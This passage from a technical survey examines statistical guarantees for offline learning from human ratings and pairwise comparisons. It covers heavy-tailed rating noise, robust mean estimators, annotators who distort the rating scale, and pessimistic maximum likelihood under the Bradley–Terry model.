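Setting the constants to 1 shows the mechanism but exaggerates the damage at this sample size. For an exact figure, suppose the noise is ε|ε| scaled to standard deviation 1, the mean ratings differ by 1, and the learner uses the LCB penalty for light-tailed noise with σ = 1. The penalty for a single rating is then 6.65. The learner chooses a poor action if the error in that action's rating exceeds about 7.56, which has probability 0.00015. Slightly more than half of data sets with 5,000 ratings contain at least one error this large. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the learner would fail in about one data set in ten billion.

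The same penalty fails with the pool of careful and careless annotators. The penalty for a single rating is 6.65 × 1.84, or about 12.3, and on average the noise exceeds it in between three and four of the 5,000 ratings. This noise is technically light-tailed, since a Gaussian with standard deviation 5 bounds its tails up to a constant. But the variance understates those tails, so a learner that relies on the variance sets its penalty too low.

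The failure can also require an enormous sample to appear. In Ji and colleagues' example, the best action has true reward 3/4, the others have 1/2, and the rating function is r² + r²ε|ε|. The learner must use a bound that also covers actions with reward 1, so the penalty allows for four times the standard deviation of the poor actions' ratings. With σ and the penalty's constants equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the expected number of misleading ratings reaches one only at about 200 trillion records. A smaller c_b lowers this figure. In the theorem, the required sample size is part of an unspecified constant, so a practitioner cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given data set is at risk.

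### A penalty with a higher power of the logarithm

The repair that Ji and colleagues propose is to raise the logarithm to the power q:

b = c_b √( V² (log(SA/δ))^q / m ).

The penalty for one rating, in units of the standard deviation, is now L^(q/2) instead of √L. With this penalty, the tail formula gives exp(−L) = δ/(SA), the failure probability that the LCB proof requires for each action. The rest of that proof then applies to the mean ratings. Converting a loss in mean rating into a loss in true reward requires the inverse of h̄, which can slow the rate when the annotator distorts the scale.

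In the example with constants set to 1, the original penalty was 4.6 standard deviations for one rating and 0.065 for the best action's 5,000 ratings. The wider penalty raises these to 21.4 and 0.30 for q = 2, and to 99 and 1.4 for q = 3. Misleading ratings become as rare as in the Gaussian case, but the best action needs a larger lead or more data.

This penalty is larger than necessary, because averages of many ratings are nearly Gaussian. For the ε|ε| example, Ji and colleagues give a sharper penalty with two terms, √(64σ⁴ log(SA/δ)/m) + 8σ² log(SA/δ)/m. With one rating and σ = 1, the second term contributes 171 of the total 208. With 5,000 ratings, it contributes only about 6%, and most of the penalty comes from the usual square-root term.

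As stated, the positive theorem does not cover the bandit from the failure theorem, because it requires n to exceed 8 log(2SA/δ) divided by the smallest positive probability of any action in the data. In that bandit the smallest probability is about 1/(2n²), so the requirement becomes n > 16n² log(2n²/δ), which never holds. But the proof needs adequate counts only for the best policy's actions, and the theorem would cover the bandit if its condition used the smallest probability among those actions instead.

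Ji and colleagues describe this theorem as covering the case where the learner fully knows the noise distribution. But the penalty uses only the variance bound, the degree q and a constant that depends on q. An upper bound on q is enough, since overestimating q only widens the penalty. Their own repair therefore weakens the claim that the learner must know the shape of the noise.

### Fixed bandits and growing ones

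The bandit in the failure theorem grows with the data, so the theorem does not rule out convergence on a fixed bandit. On a fixed bandit, the averages approach the mean ratings, as they do for the greedy learner, and the penalties go to zero. The algorithm therefore converges on every fixed problem that Ji and colleagues' model and single-policy coverage allow, although they describe it as not converging.

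This convergence may come far too late to help. If the bandit still has 100 million actions, with the same scaled ε|ε| noise and difference of 1 in mean ratings, increasing the data from 10,000 records to 200 million gives each poor action one rating on average. About 37 million poor actions then have exactly one rating, and roughly 5,000 of those ratings are misleading, compared with fewer than one before, so the extra data makes the learner's mistake almost certain. It takes around four billion records, or 20 per poor action, to reduce the number of actions with exactly one rating to about four, and averages of several ratings rarely mislead.

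The failure theorem is a good reason to distrust a variance-based penalty for written responses, few of which have more than one rating. It does not suggest that ratings are insufficient for learning, since a better penalty can use the same ratings.

### Bounded rating scales

Most rating forms have a lowest and a highest score. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, implies that any random number confined to an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with parameter w/2, whatever the shape of its distribution. The penalty

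b = w √( log(2SA/δ) / (2m) )

is therefore valid for every action at once, and the LCB guarantee for light-tailed noise applies to the mean ratings. The learner needs to know only the ends of the scale, which are printed on the form.

On a scale from 1 to 5, with 100 million actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 13.3 for an action with one rating and 0.19 for an action with 5,000. An action needs at least 12 ratings before its score can rise above the bottom of the scale, so a single rating can never mislead the learner.

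Ji and colleagues' model excludes all such scales. A non-constant polynomial in a Gaussian variable takes arbitrarily large values, so their annotator occasionally returns a rating of any size. Their first condition keeps the mean rating between 0 and R but does not limit individual ratings. The theorem applies more naturally to open-ended scores, such as estimates of money or time. It does not apply directly to the errors of a learned reward model, which become dangerous when a KL penalty is the only restraint on the policy.

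The penalty built from the variance can fail even when ratings are bounded. Suppose the best action always receives a 2, while each poor action receives a 5 with probability 1% and a 1 otherwise. The poor actions have a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If the learner puts this standard deviation into the penalty for light-tailed noise, it subtracts 2.65 from the score of an action with one rating. A poor action whose only rating is a 5 then scores 2.35, above the best action, which scores 1.96 with 5,000 ratings. About 50 of the 5,000 poor actions with a rating receive a 5, so the learner almost always chooses a poor action.

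In this example the failure stops at about 230,000 records, when the growing logarithm makes the penalty larger than the 3 points separating a 5 from a 2. The example does not need Gaussian polynomials, but its failure has the same cause as the one in the failure theorem. The variance does not bound the largest error in a single rating, which here is bounded instead by the width of the scale.

Bounded rating scales also affect the argument that Ji and colleagues base on their theorem. They contrast the failure under ratings with a positive result for pairwise comparisons, and suggest that noise in ratings may require data with stronger coverage. But a comparison has only two possible answers, so its noise is always bounded. Their contrast is therefore as much between bounded and unbounded feedback as between comparisons and ratings.

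Hoeffding's penalty is larger than necessary when the scale is much wider than the typical error. On a scale from 0 to 1,000 with errors of about 10, the penalty for every action is as large as if errors of several hundred were common. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for online learners, which choose their own actions and observe the results. When the learner knows the variance in each round, the paper's bound on its total loss depends on the accumulated variance and only logarithmically on the range.

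### Learning from a variance bound alone

If ratings are unbounded, the learner can still manage with the variance bound that Ji and colleagues already give it. The plain average has a valid penalty based on the variance, because Chebyshev's inequality shows that the average of m ratings misses its mean by more than V√(SA/(δm)) with probability at most δ/(SA). In the example with 100 million actions, the penalty for a single rating is about 45,000 standard deviations, which is large enough to prevent an action from being chosen because of one lucky rating. But the penalty for the best action, which has 5,000 ratings, is still 632 standard deviations, so the guarantee is useless.

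Other estimates of the mean do much better. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several, including the median-of-means. To compute it, one divides the ratings into k blocks of equal size, averages each and takes the median of the averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of g ratings is within 2V/√g of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k block averages can be further off than that only if at least half of the averages are. Each average is further off with probability at most 1/4, independently of the others, so the probability that at least half are is at most exp(−k/8). With k equal to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the error from m ratings is at most V√(32 log(1/δ)/m) with probability at least 1 − δ, if the blocks divide evenly. The number of ratings needed for a given error therefore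 grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, as it does for Gaussian noise, although the proof uses only the variance of the noise.

Combining this lemma with the LCB proof gives a guarantee for offline ratings. Ji and colleagues do not consider this combination, which is an inference from the lemma. The learner proceeds as follows.

1. It sets k to 8 log(SA/δ), rounded up.
2. If an action has at least k ratings, the learner divides them into k blocks, leaving out any remainder, and computes the median of the block averages. It subtracts 2V/√g, where g is the number of ratings in a block.
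3. If an action has fewer than k ratings, its score is 0.

Each median-of-means score exceeds the action's mean rating with probability at most δ/(SA), so with probability at least 1 − δ none does. A score of 0 never exceeds the mean rating, because the first condition on h keeps mean ratings at or above 0. All scores are then lower bounds at once, and the argument for pessimism requires only this. The loss in mean rating is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best action, provided that action has k ratings.

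With one situation, the best action has at least n/(2C\*) records with high probability. Apart from rounding, the loss in mean rating is therefore at most

16V √( C\* log(A/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is at least 16C\* log(A/δ). The bound depends on C\*, A and n in the same way as the one for light-tailed noise, with a constant four times as large. It holds uniformly over all noise distributions with variance at most V², so the learner does not need q, and the noise need not come from a Gaussian polynomial.

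For the bandit with 100 million actions, k is 172. Every poor action has one rating, or occasionally two, and scores 0. The best action's 5,000 ratings make 172 blocks of 29, and its penalty is 0.37V. If its mean rating exceeds the others' by V, then with probability at least 95% its score is above 0 and the learner chooses it. The same rule works on the growing family of bandits in the failure theorem, because k grows like the logarithm of n while the best action has about n/2 ratings. The rule uses no more information about the noise than the failing algorithm had. The failure theorem therefore shows that plain averages with a particular penalty are inadequate, not that a learner needs information about the shape of the noise.

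Catoni's estimator, which Lugosi and Mendelson also describe, further reduces the extra penalty from heavy tails. The plain average is the value y at which the deviations of the ratings from y sum to zero. Catoni's estimator is defined in the same way, except that it first applies a function to each deviation that grows only logarithmically for large deviations, so an extreme rating has little influence. Setting its parameter requires only an upper bound on the variance. At the same confidence level, the estimator needs at least 45 ratings of an action. With 5,000 ratings its penalty is 0.094V, which equals the light-tailed penalty to three decimal places, so heavy tails add almost nothing to the penalty for an action with thousands of ratings.

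Both estimators require the learner to fix δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable in general, since no single estimator can have Gaussian-like accuracy at widely different confidence levels for every distribution with finite variance. This requirement matters little here because LCB needs a chosen δ anyway. A false variance bound is more serious, since the penalties would then be too small.

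Under the second condition, which makes the noise symmetric, the learner can get a valid lower bound even without a variance bound. A rating lies above its mean with probability at most one half, so the lowest of m independent ratings lies above the mean with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. With 31 ratings, 2⁻ᵐ is below δ/A in the example. The lowest rating is a crude bound because it does not approach the mean as m grows. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) develops a better bound for online learning, using medians of means. With symmetric rewards, its guarantee is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the learner does not need to know any of the moments.

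### Published methods for heavy-tailed rewards

The online version of the median-of-means learner predates the ratings problem. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) replaces the plain average in an optimistic learner with a median-of-means and bounds the resulting loss. An offline learner can't try an uncertain action again, as an online learner can, so the rule for actions with fewer than k ratings matters much more.

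For offline problems, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average with a nonlinear estimator and analyses the loss of the policy it selects. The published method closest to the median-of-means rule is in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023). It divides the whole data set into K parts and runs an existing offline algorithm on each, which gives K estimates of every action's long-term value. The learner then chooses the action for which a low quantile of these estimates is highest. Using the quantile limits the influence of extreme rewards and also penalises rare actions, because their estimates vary more between the parts.

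The guarantee requires only that the average of |reward|^(1+α) is finite for some α between 0 and 1, which is a weaker condition on the noise than finite variance. The error then shrinks as n^(−α/(1+α)), where n is the amount of data. This is the usual 1/√n when α = 1, but it slows to n^(−1/3) when α = 1/2, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces the error tenfold instead of about thirtyfold.

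Zhu, Wan and colleagues prove that the quantile is a lower bound on an action's value with high probability. However, they do not bound the loss of the chosen policy under single-policy coverage, which is the guarantee needed for ratings. They also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the data is positive. For a bandit with a separate parameter for each action, this eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest action, so the assumption amounts to full coverage. The error is multiplied by the inverse of this eigenvalue. In the bandit with 100 million actions, the inverse is about 200 million, and it is still two million after multiplication by 1/√n.

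They also tested the method in experiments that go beyond this theory. They added artificial heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in standard collections of simulated robot data and compared several versions of one offline algorithm. Their robust versions improved on the original in every case, by 30% on one data set of expert running behaviour and by 200% in a simulated kitchen. Averaging the K estimates instead of taking their median made performance worse, because each part had less data and the average offered no protection against extreme values. The version with the low quantile beat the one with the median in almost all cases. These results support the method, but because all the noise was artificial, they don't show how heavy the tails of human ratings are.

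## Human ratings that keep the order but distort the scale

A learner that handles heavy tails still estimates mean ratings, but suboptimality is measured in true reward. In the rating model of Ji and colleagues, the mean rating h̄(r) rises with the true reward r, so the best action can still be identified. Problems arise where h̄ is nearly flat, because two actions can then differ clearly in true reward but hardly at all in mean rating.

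In their example, an action with true reward r has mean rating h̄(r) = r², so two actions with true rewards 0.1 and 0 have mean ratings 0.01 and 0. A learner whose estimates of these means are off by 0.01 may pick the worse action and get 0.1 less true reward. In general, an error of e at the bottom of the rating scale can reduce the true reward by h̄⁻¹(e), the true reward of an action whose mean rating is e. For the squared scale, this is √e.

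Knowing h̄ would not help the learner, because converting both averages back into true rewards leaves their order unchanged. If rewards add up over several steps, however, the same distortion can change which behaviour appears best, and more data will not correct the mistake. For example, two steps worth 0.6 each are better than one worth 1 and one worth 0, but if the distortion squares each reward, the totals become 0.72 and 1.

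### The upper and lower bounds

Ji and colleagues prove an upper bound for the LCB algorithm with the wider penalty, the one that raises the logarithm to the power q. Under single-policy coverage and for large enough n, the loss is with high probability at most

c × average over s ~ ρ of h̄⁻¹( V √( (log(SA/δ))^q / (n d(s, π\*(s))) ) ),

where V² bounds the variance of the ratings and c depends on q. The expression inside h̄⁻¹ is the usual error of an average rating of the best action. The function h̄⁻¹ then converts it into true reward.

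Their lower bound assumes full coverage of the most favourable kind, in which every action in every situation has the same probability 1/(SA). For every n of at least 60 and at least 48σ⁴, they state, there is a bandit on which the LCB algorithm loses on average at least

c₀ h̄⁻¹( V/√n ).

The bandit in the proof has one situation and two actions. Each action has about half of the ratings, so the two penalties nearly cancel. Ji and colleagues say the result holds whatever penalty the algorithm uses, and conclude that the annotator's distortion limits the learner even when the data cover everything.

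For the squared scale, both bounds become multiples of n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while the usual n^(−1/2) is 0.01. Halving the loss takes sixteen times as much data at the slower rate, compared with four times at the faster one. Reaching 0.01 at the slower rate would take 100 million ratings.

The constants weaken the guarantee further. With one situation, two equally covered actions, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit upper bound for the squared scale is about 1.5 at n = 10,000, which exceeds the range of the reward. It takes just over 300 million ratings for the bound to fall below 0.1.

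### An error in the lower bound

The lower bound can't support the slower rate, because one of the model's own conditions excludes it. The condition requires that, for some constant C₂ and all r₁ ≥ r₂,

h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C₂ h̄(r₁ − r₂).

Divide the range from 0 to R into N equal steps. The condition limits the rise of h̄ over each step to C₂ h̄(R/N), and adding up the steps gives

h̄(R) ≤ N C₂ h̄(R/N).

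So h̄(R/N) is at least h̄(R)/(C₂N), which means h̄ rises at least linearly from zero. An error of e on the rating scale then leads to a loss of at most a constant times e in true reward, and h̄⁻¹(V/√n) is at most a constant times 1/√n. For every annotator the theorem covers, the lower bound is no larger than the ordinary rate.

The other half of the condition similarly limits h̄⁻¹. If h̄ is continuous, the two halves together imply that the annotator scales every difference in reward by a factor between two fixed positive numbers. This scaling changes the constant in the loss but not the rate.

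The squared scale violates the condition, as the check with rewards of 1 and 0.99 showed. The proof of the n^(−1/4) corollary still proceeds as if the condition held. It gives the two actions true rewards ½ + σn^(−1/4) and ½, in the middle of the scale, where r² is not flat. With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 and the mean ratings are 0.36 and 0.25. Each action has about 5,000 ratings, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The true difference of 0.11 is ten times as large, so the learner almost never confuses the actions. The ratio of the true difference to the standard deviation grows in proportion to n^(1/4).

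Moving both actions to the bottom of the scale does not fully repair the corollary. In the example the noise is r²ε|ε|, so it shrinks along with the mean rating. An average rating equals r²(1 + Z), where Z is an average of the ε|ε| terms, so the noise changes every estimate by a similar percentage. A learner that picks the higher of two such averages loses only an amount of order n^(−1/2). The algorithm of Ji and colleagues can still lose n^(−1/4) here, but only because it replaces negative scores with 0. Two poor actions may then both score 0, and the algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. This loss comes from the penalty, so it does not support the claim that the result holds for every penalty.

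The computer science bibliography dblp lists the work of Ji and colleagues only as a 2023 preprint, with no journal or conference version that might have corrected the argument.

### What survives

The upper bound holds for the squared scale because its proof uses only the other half of the condition, h̄⁻¹(r₁) − h̄⁻¹(r₂) ≤ C₁ h̄⁻¹(r₁ − r₂), and the square root satisfies this with C₁ = 1.

A more direct argument also gives a lower bound that shrinks slowly with n. Suppose the ratings equal r² plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation V at every reward level. Suppose also that the two actions have true rewards 0 and √V n^(−1/4), so their mean ratings are 0 and V/√n, and that each action has n/2 ratings. The difference between the two average ratings then has a standard deviation of 2V/√n, twice the difference in means. A learner that picks the action with the higher average rating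 therefore picks the worse action with probability 31%, and its expected loss is 0.31√V n^(−1/4). No other learner can do better both in this problem and in the one with the two actions swapped.

With V = 1 and n = 10,000, this loss is 0.031. On an undistorted scale with the same noise, the corresponding construction uses rewards 0 and V/√n and gives a loss of 0.0031.

Satisfying the condition on h̄ can also make little difference in practice. Take h̄(r) = (r² + 0.01r)/1.01, which differs from the squared scale by a small linear term. It satisfies both halves of the condition, with C₂ = 201, so the ordinary rate must eventually hold. But a rating error of 0.01 at the bottom of this scale corresponds to 0.096 in true reward, almost as much as on the squared scale. With V = 1, the linear term dominates only beyond about 100 million ratings, and until then the loss falls at roughly the rate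 n^(−1/4).

### Where on the scale the distortion hurts

The two-action problem changes with n, so it rules out a faster guarantee that holds uniformly over problems, but not a faster rate on a fixed problem. Its best action also has a very low true reward. If the best action has true reward r\* and the learner chooses one whose mean rating is lower by e, then under squared ratings the loss in true reward is r\* − √(r\*² − e), which is at most e/r\*. An annotator who squares rewards therefore does serious damage only when even the best available action is poor.

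An annotator may equally flatten the top of the scale by giving nearly full marks to everything reasonably good, as described by the function h̄(r) = 1 − (1 − r)². The table shows the loss in true reward from a rating error of 0.01 under both annotators.

| True reward of the best action | Loss with mean rating r² | Loss with mean rating 1 − (1 − r)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
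| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

The second annotator is more worrying for a language model that already writes good answers. The theorems of Ji and colleagues don't cover this case, because the half of the condition that their upper bound needs fails at the top of the scale. The expression h̄⁻¹(0.01) would give a loss of 0.005, but the true loss can be 0.1.

We can fix this by replacing h̄⁻¹(e) with the largest difference in true reward between any two actions whose mean ratings differ by at most e. The upper bound then holds for every continuous increasing h̄, without the third condition. If the noise has the same size everywhere, the two-action argument gives a matching lower bound, up to constants and logarithms. Both annotators in the table then have the n^(−1/4) rate, one because of its lowest rewards and the other because of its highest.

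### Equal bias in ratings and comparisons

So far the distortion has affected only ratings. To compare the two kinds of feedback on equal terms, Ji and colleagues put the same h̄ into the Bradley–Terry model, so that the odds of preferring one action are the exponential of the difference in mean rating. They consider one situation and two actions with mean ratings between 0 and 1. Each action receives half of the ratings, which have sub-Gaussian noise with parameter σ. By their theorem, the ratio of ratings to comparisons needed to find the better action with a given probability is below 0.25σ², so ratings would need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4.

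A direct calculation gives a stricter threshold. Let Δ be the difference in mean ratings. With n ratings, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of up to 2σ/√n, so Δ is Δ√n/(2σ) standard deviations. In a comparison, people prefer the better action with probability of about ½ + Δ/4. Over n comparisons, the observed share who prefer it has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so the margin over one half is Δ√n/2 standard deviations. Ratings and comparisons are therefore equally reliable when the number of ratings is σ² times the number of comparisons.

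For Gaussian noise the break-even point is therefore σ² = 1. For example, with Δ = 0.2 and 400 judgements of either kind, comparisons pick the better action about 98% of the time. Ratings do equally well if σ = 1, but if σ = 2 they succeed only 84% of the time and need four times as many judgements to match comparisons. The theorem implies that ratings with σ = 2 are at no disadvantage. Its proof uses a constant in Hoeffding's inequality that is four times too small, and counts the ratings of only one of the two actions. The 0.25σ² would be right if σ were the width of a bounded rating scale, because the standard deviation is then at most σ/2.

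On a scale from 0 to 1, then, ratings need at most about a quarter as many judgements as comparisons, and the qualitative conclusion stands. But that conclusion depends heavily on the assumed model of comparisons. When mean ratings lie between 0 and 1, the standard Bradley–Terry model describes very indecisive people, who prefer the better of two actions only 55% of the time when Δ is 0.2. If people respond five times as strongly to each difference, they prefer the better action 73% of the time at the same Δ. The ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed then becomes about 25σ², so comparisons need fewer judgements when σ exceeds 0.2.

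Ji and colleagues recognise that comparisons succeed in practice even though ratings have a theoretical advantage. They infer that human comparisons must in reality contain less bias and noise than ratings. That may be true, but comparisons could succeed for other reasons, and the claim needs evidence from people who have judged the same things both ways.

### How reliably people rate and compare

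The closest match to such an experiment is in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions. The paintings were in three categories, with five specialists judging each category. They first rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and, after two days of rest, compared 612 pairs in each category.

The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This gap overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each expert's ranking on a dimension drew on about 24 comparisons per painting but only one rating. Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, which is a fairer test. All five experts then agreed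 on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and 28.7% when rating. Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Some of the remaining difference may arise because a five-point scale forces many ties.

The experts also used the scale differently from one another. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, even though all of them had studied reference paintings for the levels of the scale. Different experts judged different categories, so differences between the paintings they judged may explain part of the spread. But the model of Ji and colleagues uses a single h̄ for all ratings, which looks doubtful here.

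If each annotator has their own increasing function and the learner assigns annotators at random, the average of these functions is also increasing, and the best action keeps the highest mean rating. Without random assignment, the order can reverse, for instance when a generous annotator rates the worse answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because an increasing function never changes which of two answers one person prefers.

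The comparisons have their own irregularities, though. Individual experts chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of their comparisons, which would suggest a position bias if the order was random. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, because they always rated them first.

Comparisons also took about 108 expert-hours, against about 7 for ratings. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For three experts' ratings, the corresponding figure was 0.910. Three experts spent about 1.4 hours on their ratings, while one expert spent about 7 hours on comparisons, so hiring more raters looks like the better use of a small budget. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because fewer comparisons might have sufficed. In a trial that used a model's judgements instead of experts',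 the ranking had nearly stopped improving well before the 612th pair. The correlations also measure the stability of each method's ranking, not its accuracy.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment in which eight people judged how well captions matched images, with ten questions for each type of judgement. When their ratings were converted into comparisons and ties were dropped, two raters agreed 85% of the time on average. They agreed 95% of the time when comparing captions of different images and 90% when comparing two captions of the same image.

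The items differed between the tasks, and the 95% figure is due in large part to easy questions. The captions in those pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on the original data set's 1-to-5 scale, compared with about 1.4 for all pairs of rated items. The same-image pairs are a better test because they differed by only 1.16 points, and people still agreed more often than when rating. However, with eight people and ten questions, the 90% figure reflects just four dissenting votes out of 80.

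Minni and colleagues accept the hypothesis that comparing is faster, but their own times hardly support it. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5, and participants differed from one another by far more than that gap. They cite an experiment by Bethi and colleagues on judging art, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. The experts in the painting study needed 21 to 28 seconds per comparison and 12 to 46 per rated painting, so the relative speed seems to depend on the task.

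Their machine learning experiment bears more directly on how many judgements of each kind a learner needs. They trained similar models on 12,485 ratings or the same number of comparisons, then tested how well each model ranked new captions. The rank correlation was 0.812 with ratings and 0.804 with comparisons. But they computed the comparisons from average ratings, so these labels had none of the extra noise or bias that people add when they compare. The result suggests that reducing ratings to an order has little effect on how well a model learns to rank, but it does not show whether human comparisons are better than human ratings.

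In both studies, comparisons produced moderately more agreement per judgement than ratings did. Neither study measures how far the judgements depart from a true reward, which the theory calls bias. If every annotator overvalues long captions or ornate paintings, that shared error will increase their agreement, whether they rate or compare.

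## Pairwise comparisons with a linear reward

Comparison data contain choices but no scores, so the learner must infer which rewards would make those choices likely. Zhu and colleagues study the case where rewards are linear in known features. Their penalised method can avoid the constant loss of the greedy policy, but this depends on the choice of baseline. The method's guarantee also weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

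### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Each action a in situation s has a vector φ(s, a) of d numerical features. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s, a) = ⟨θ\*, φ(s, a)⟩, and the learner knows the features but not the weights θ\*. Every feature vector has norm at most L and θ\* has norm at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB. Reward models for language models have a similar form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers often add a small linear layer that turns the language model's final hidden state into a single score. The hidden state corresponds to φ and the layer's weights to θ. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed, although developers can also train the network that produces it.

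For the i-th comparison, let xᵢ be the features of the chosen action minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + exp(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)). The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) θ̂ therefore minimises

ℓ(θ) = (1/n) × sum over i of log( 1 + exp(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) )

among weight vectors that are no longer than B and whose entries sum to zero. When every action has a feature of its own, the second condition removes the constant that one could add to all rewards without changing any answer. The loss ℓ is convex, so standard software can minimise it, but several weight vectors may reach the same minimum.

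### The error bound and its proof

The error measure uses the matrix Σ, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the data. The length of a vector u in this measure is

‖u‖_Σ = √( (1/n) × sum over i of ⟨u, xᵢ⟩² ),

so ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ is the root mean squared error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

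where C is a universal constant and γ depends only on the range of the rewards. The small number λ gives every direction a little weight, including those that the data do not contain. If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero and the error shrinks as √(d/n).

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with its slope at the true weights. Moving the weights by u changes the i-th reward difference by ⟨u, xᵢ⟩. The second derivative of the i-th term of the loss in the direction u is p(1 − p)⟨u, xᵢ⟩², where p is the modelled probability of the choice. Let γ be the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the permitted weights. The second derivative of the whole loss in any direction u is then at least a constant times γ‖u‖²_Σ.

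At the true weights θ\*, the gradient of the loss is an average of n independent terms, each a feature difference multiplied by (answer minus its probability). These terms have mean zero. With d features, their average has size at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ\*, the increase in loss due to curvature between the two points is at most the decrease due to the gradient. The error in θ̂ is therefore at most the size of the gradient divided by the curvature, which gives the bound with λ = 0.

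### Directions that the error measure leaves out

If a direction u is perpendicular to every xᵢ, then ‖u‖_Σ is zero, and moving the weights along u changes no predicted answer. Suppose one feature is the length of a response and people only compared responses of equal length. The data then carry no information about the weight on length. An estimate could contain a large bonus for long responses and still have zero error by this measure. An optimiser that can produce long responses would exploit the bonus.

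Most real data sets vary at least a little in every direction, so the matrix is invertible, but errors can still be large in directions where the data vary little.

### Four actions and one misleading answer

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample uses such a direction. It has one situation, four actions and true weights θ\* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). People make n − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, and one of actions 2 and 3.

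The first pair differs only in the second feature, so its many comparisons determine θ₂ precisely. The other pair differs only in the first feature, so the estimate of θ₁ depends almost entirely on one answer. Action 3 has a reward 1 higher than action 2, but people prefer action 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If they do, the likelihood keeps increasing as θ₁ grows, and only the bound B = 2 on the length of the weight vector limits the estimate. The table gives the estimated rewards for large n.

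| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate after the misleading answer | Estimate after the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After the misleading answer, the greedy learner picks action 2 and loses 1.1 if its estimate of θ₂ is negative. Otherwise, it picks action 1 and loses 1.0. The error in θ₁ is 2.36, but at n = 500 it contributes only about 0.11 to the root mean squared error.

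Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but their argument requires n above 500 and an accurate estimate of θ₂. A simpler argument gives a larger lower bound. If the estimate of θ₁ is positive, action 1 scores above action 4 and action 2 above action 3, whatever the estimate of θ₂. A direct calculation shows that after the misleading answer this happens at least 97% of the time for every n above 1, so the expected loss is at least 0.26.

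The theorem is stated for a single sampling distribution for all n, but here the distribution changes with n because the share of comparisons between actions 2 and 3 is 1/n. If that share were fixed and positive, the greedy learner would eventually succeed, as in the first section's example with a single poor rating.

The greedy learner can fail under a fixed design if we change the example slightly so that nobody ever compares actions 2 and 3. The data then do not determine θ₁. Zhu and colleagues allow the procedure to return any minimiser of the loss, so it may return one with a positive θ₁ at every sample size. Software that returns the minimiser with the smallest norm would choose θ₁ near −0.05 and find the best action once θ₂ is accurate. Whether the greedy learner fails would therefore depend on which minimiser the software returns.

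### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The pessimistic MLE of Zhu and colleagues applies the penalty to weight vectors instead of separate actions.

1. It computes θ̂ and collects all permitted weight vectors θ whose distance from θ̂, measured by ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI), is no larger than the error bound.
2. It scores each policy π by the smallest value of ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ over this set, where φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector over situations and v is a reference vector chosen in advance.
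3. It returns the policy with the highest score.

With probability at least 1 − δ the set contains θ\*, and the decomposition from the first section then gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(π\*) − v)‖.

The last factor replaces the concentrability coefficient. It is large when φ(π\*) − v points in a direction that few comparisons cover. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of π\* on both sides, so the learner competes with every policy the data cover well.

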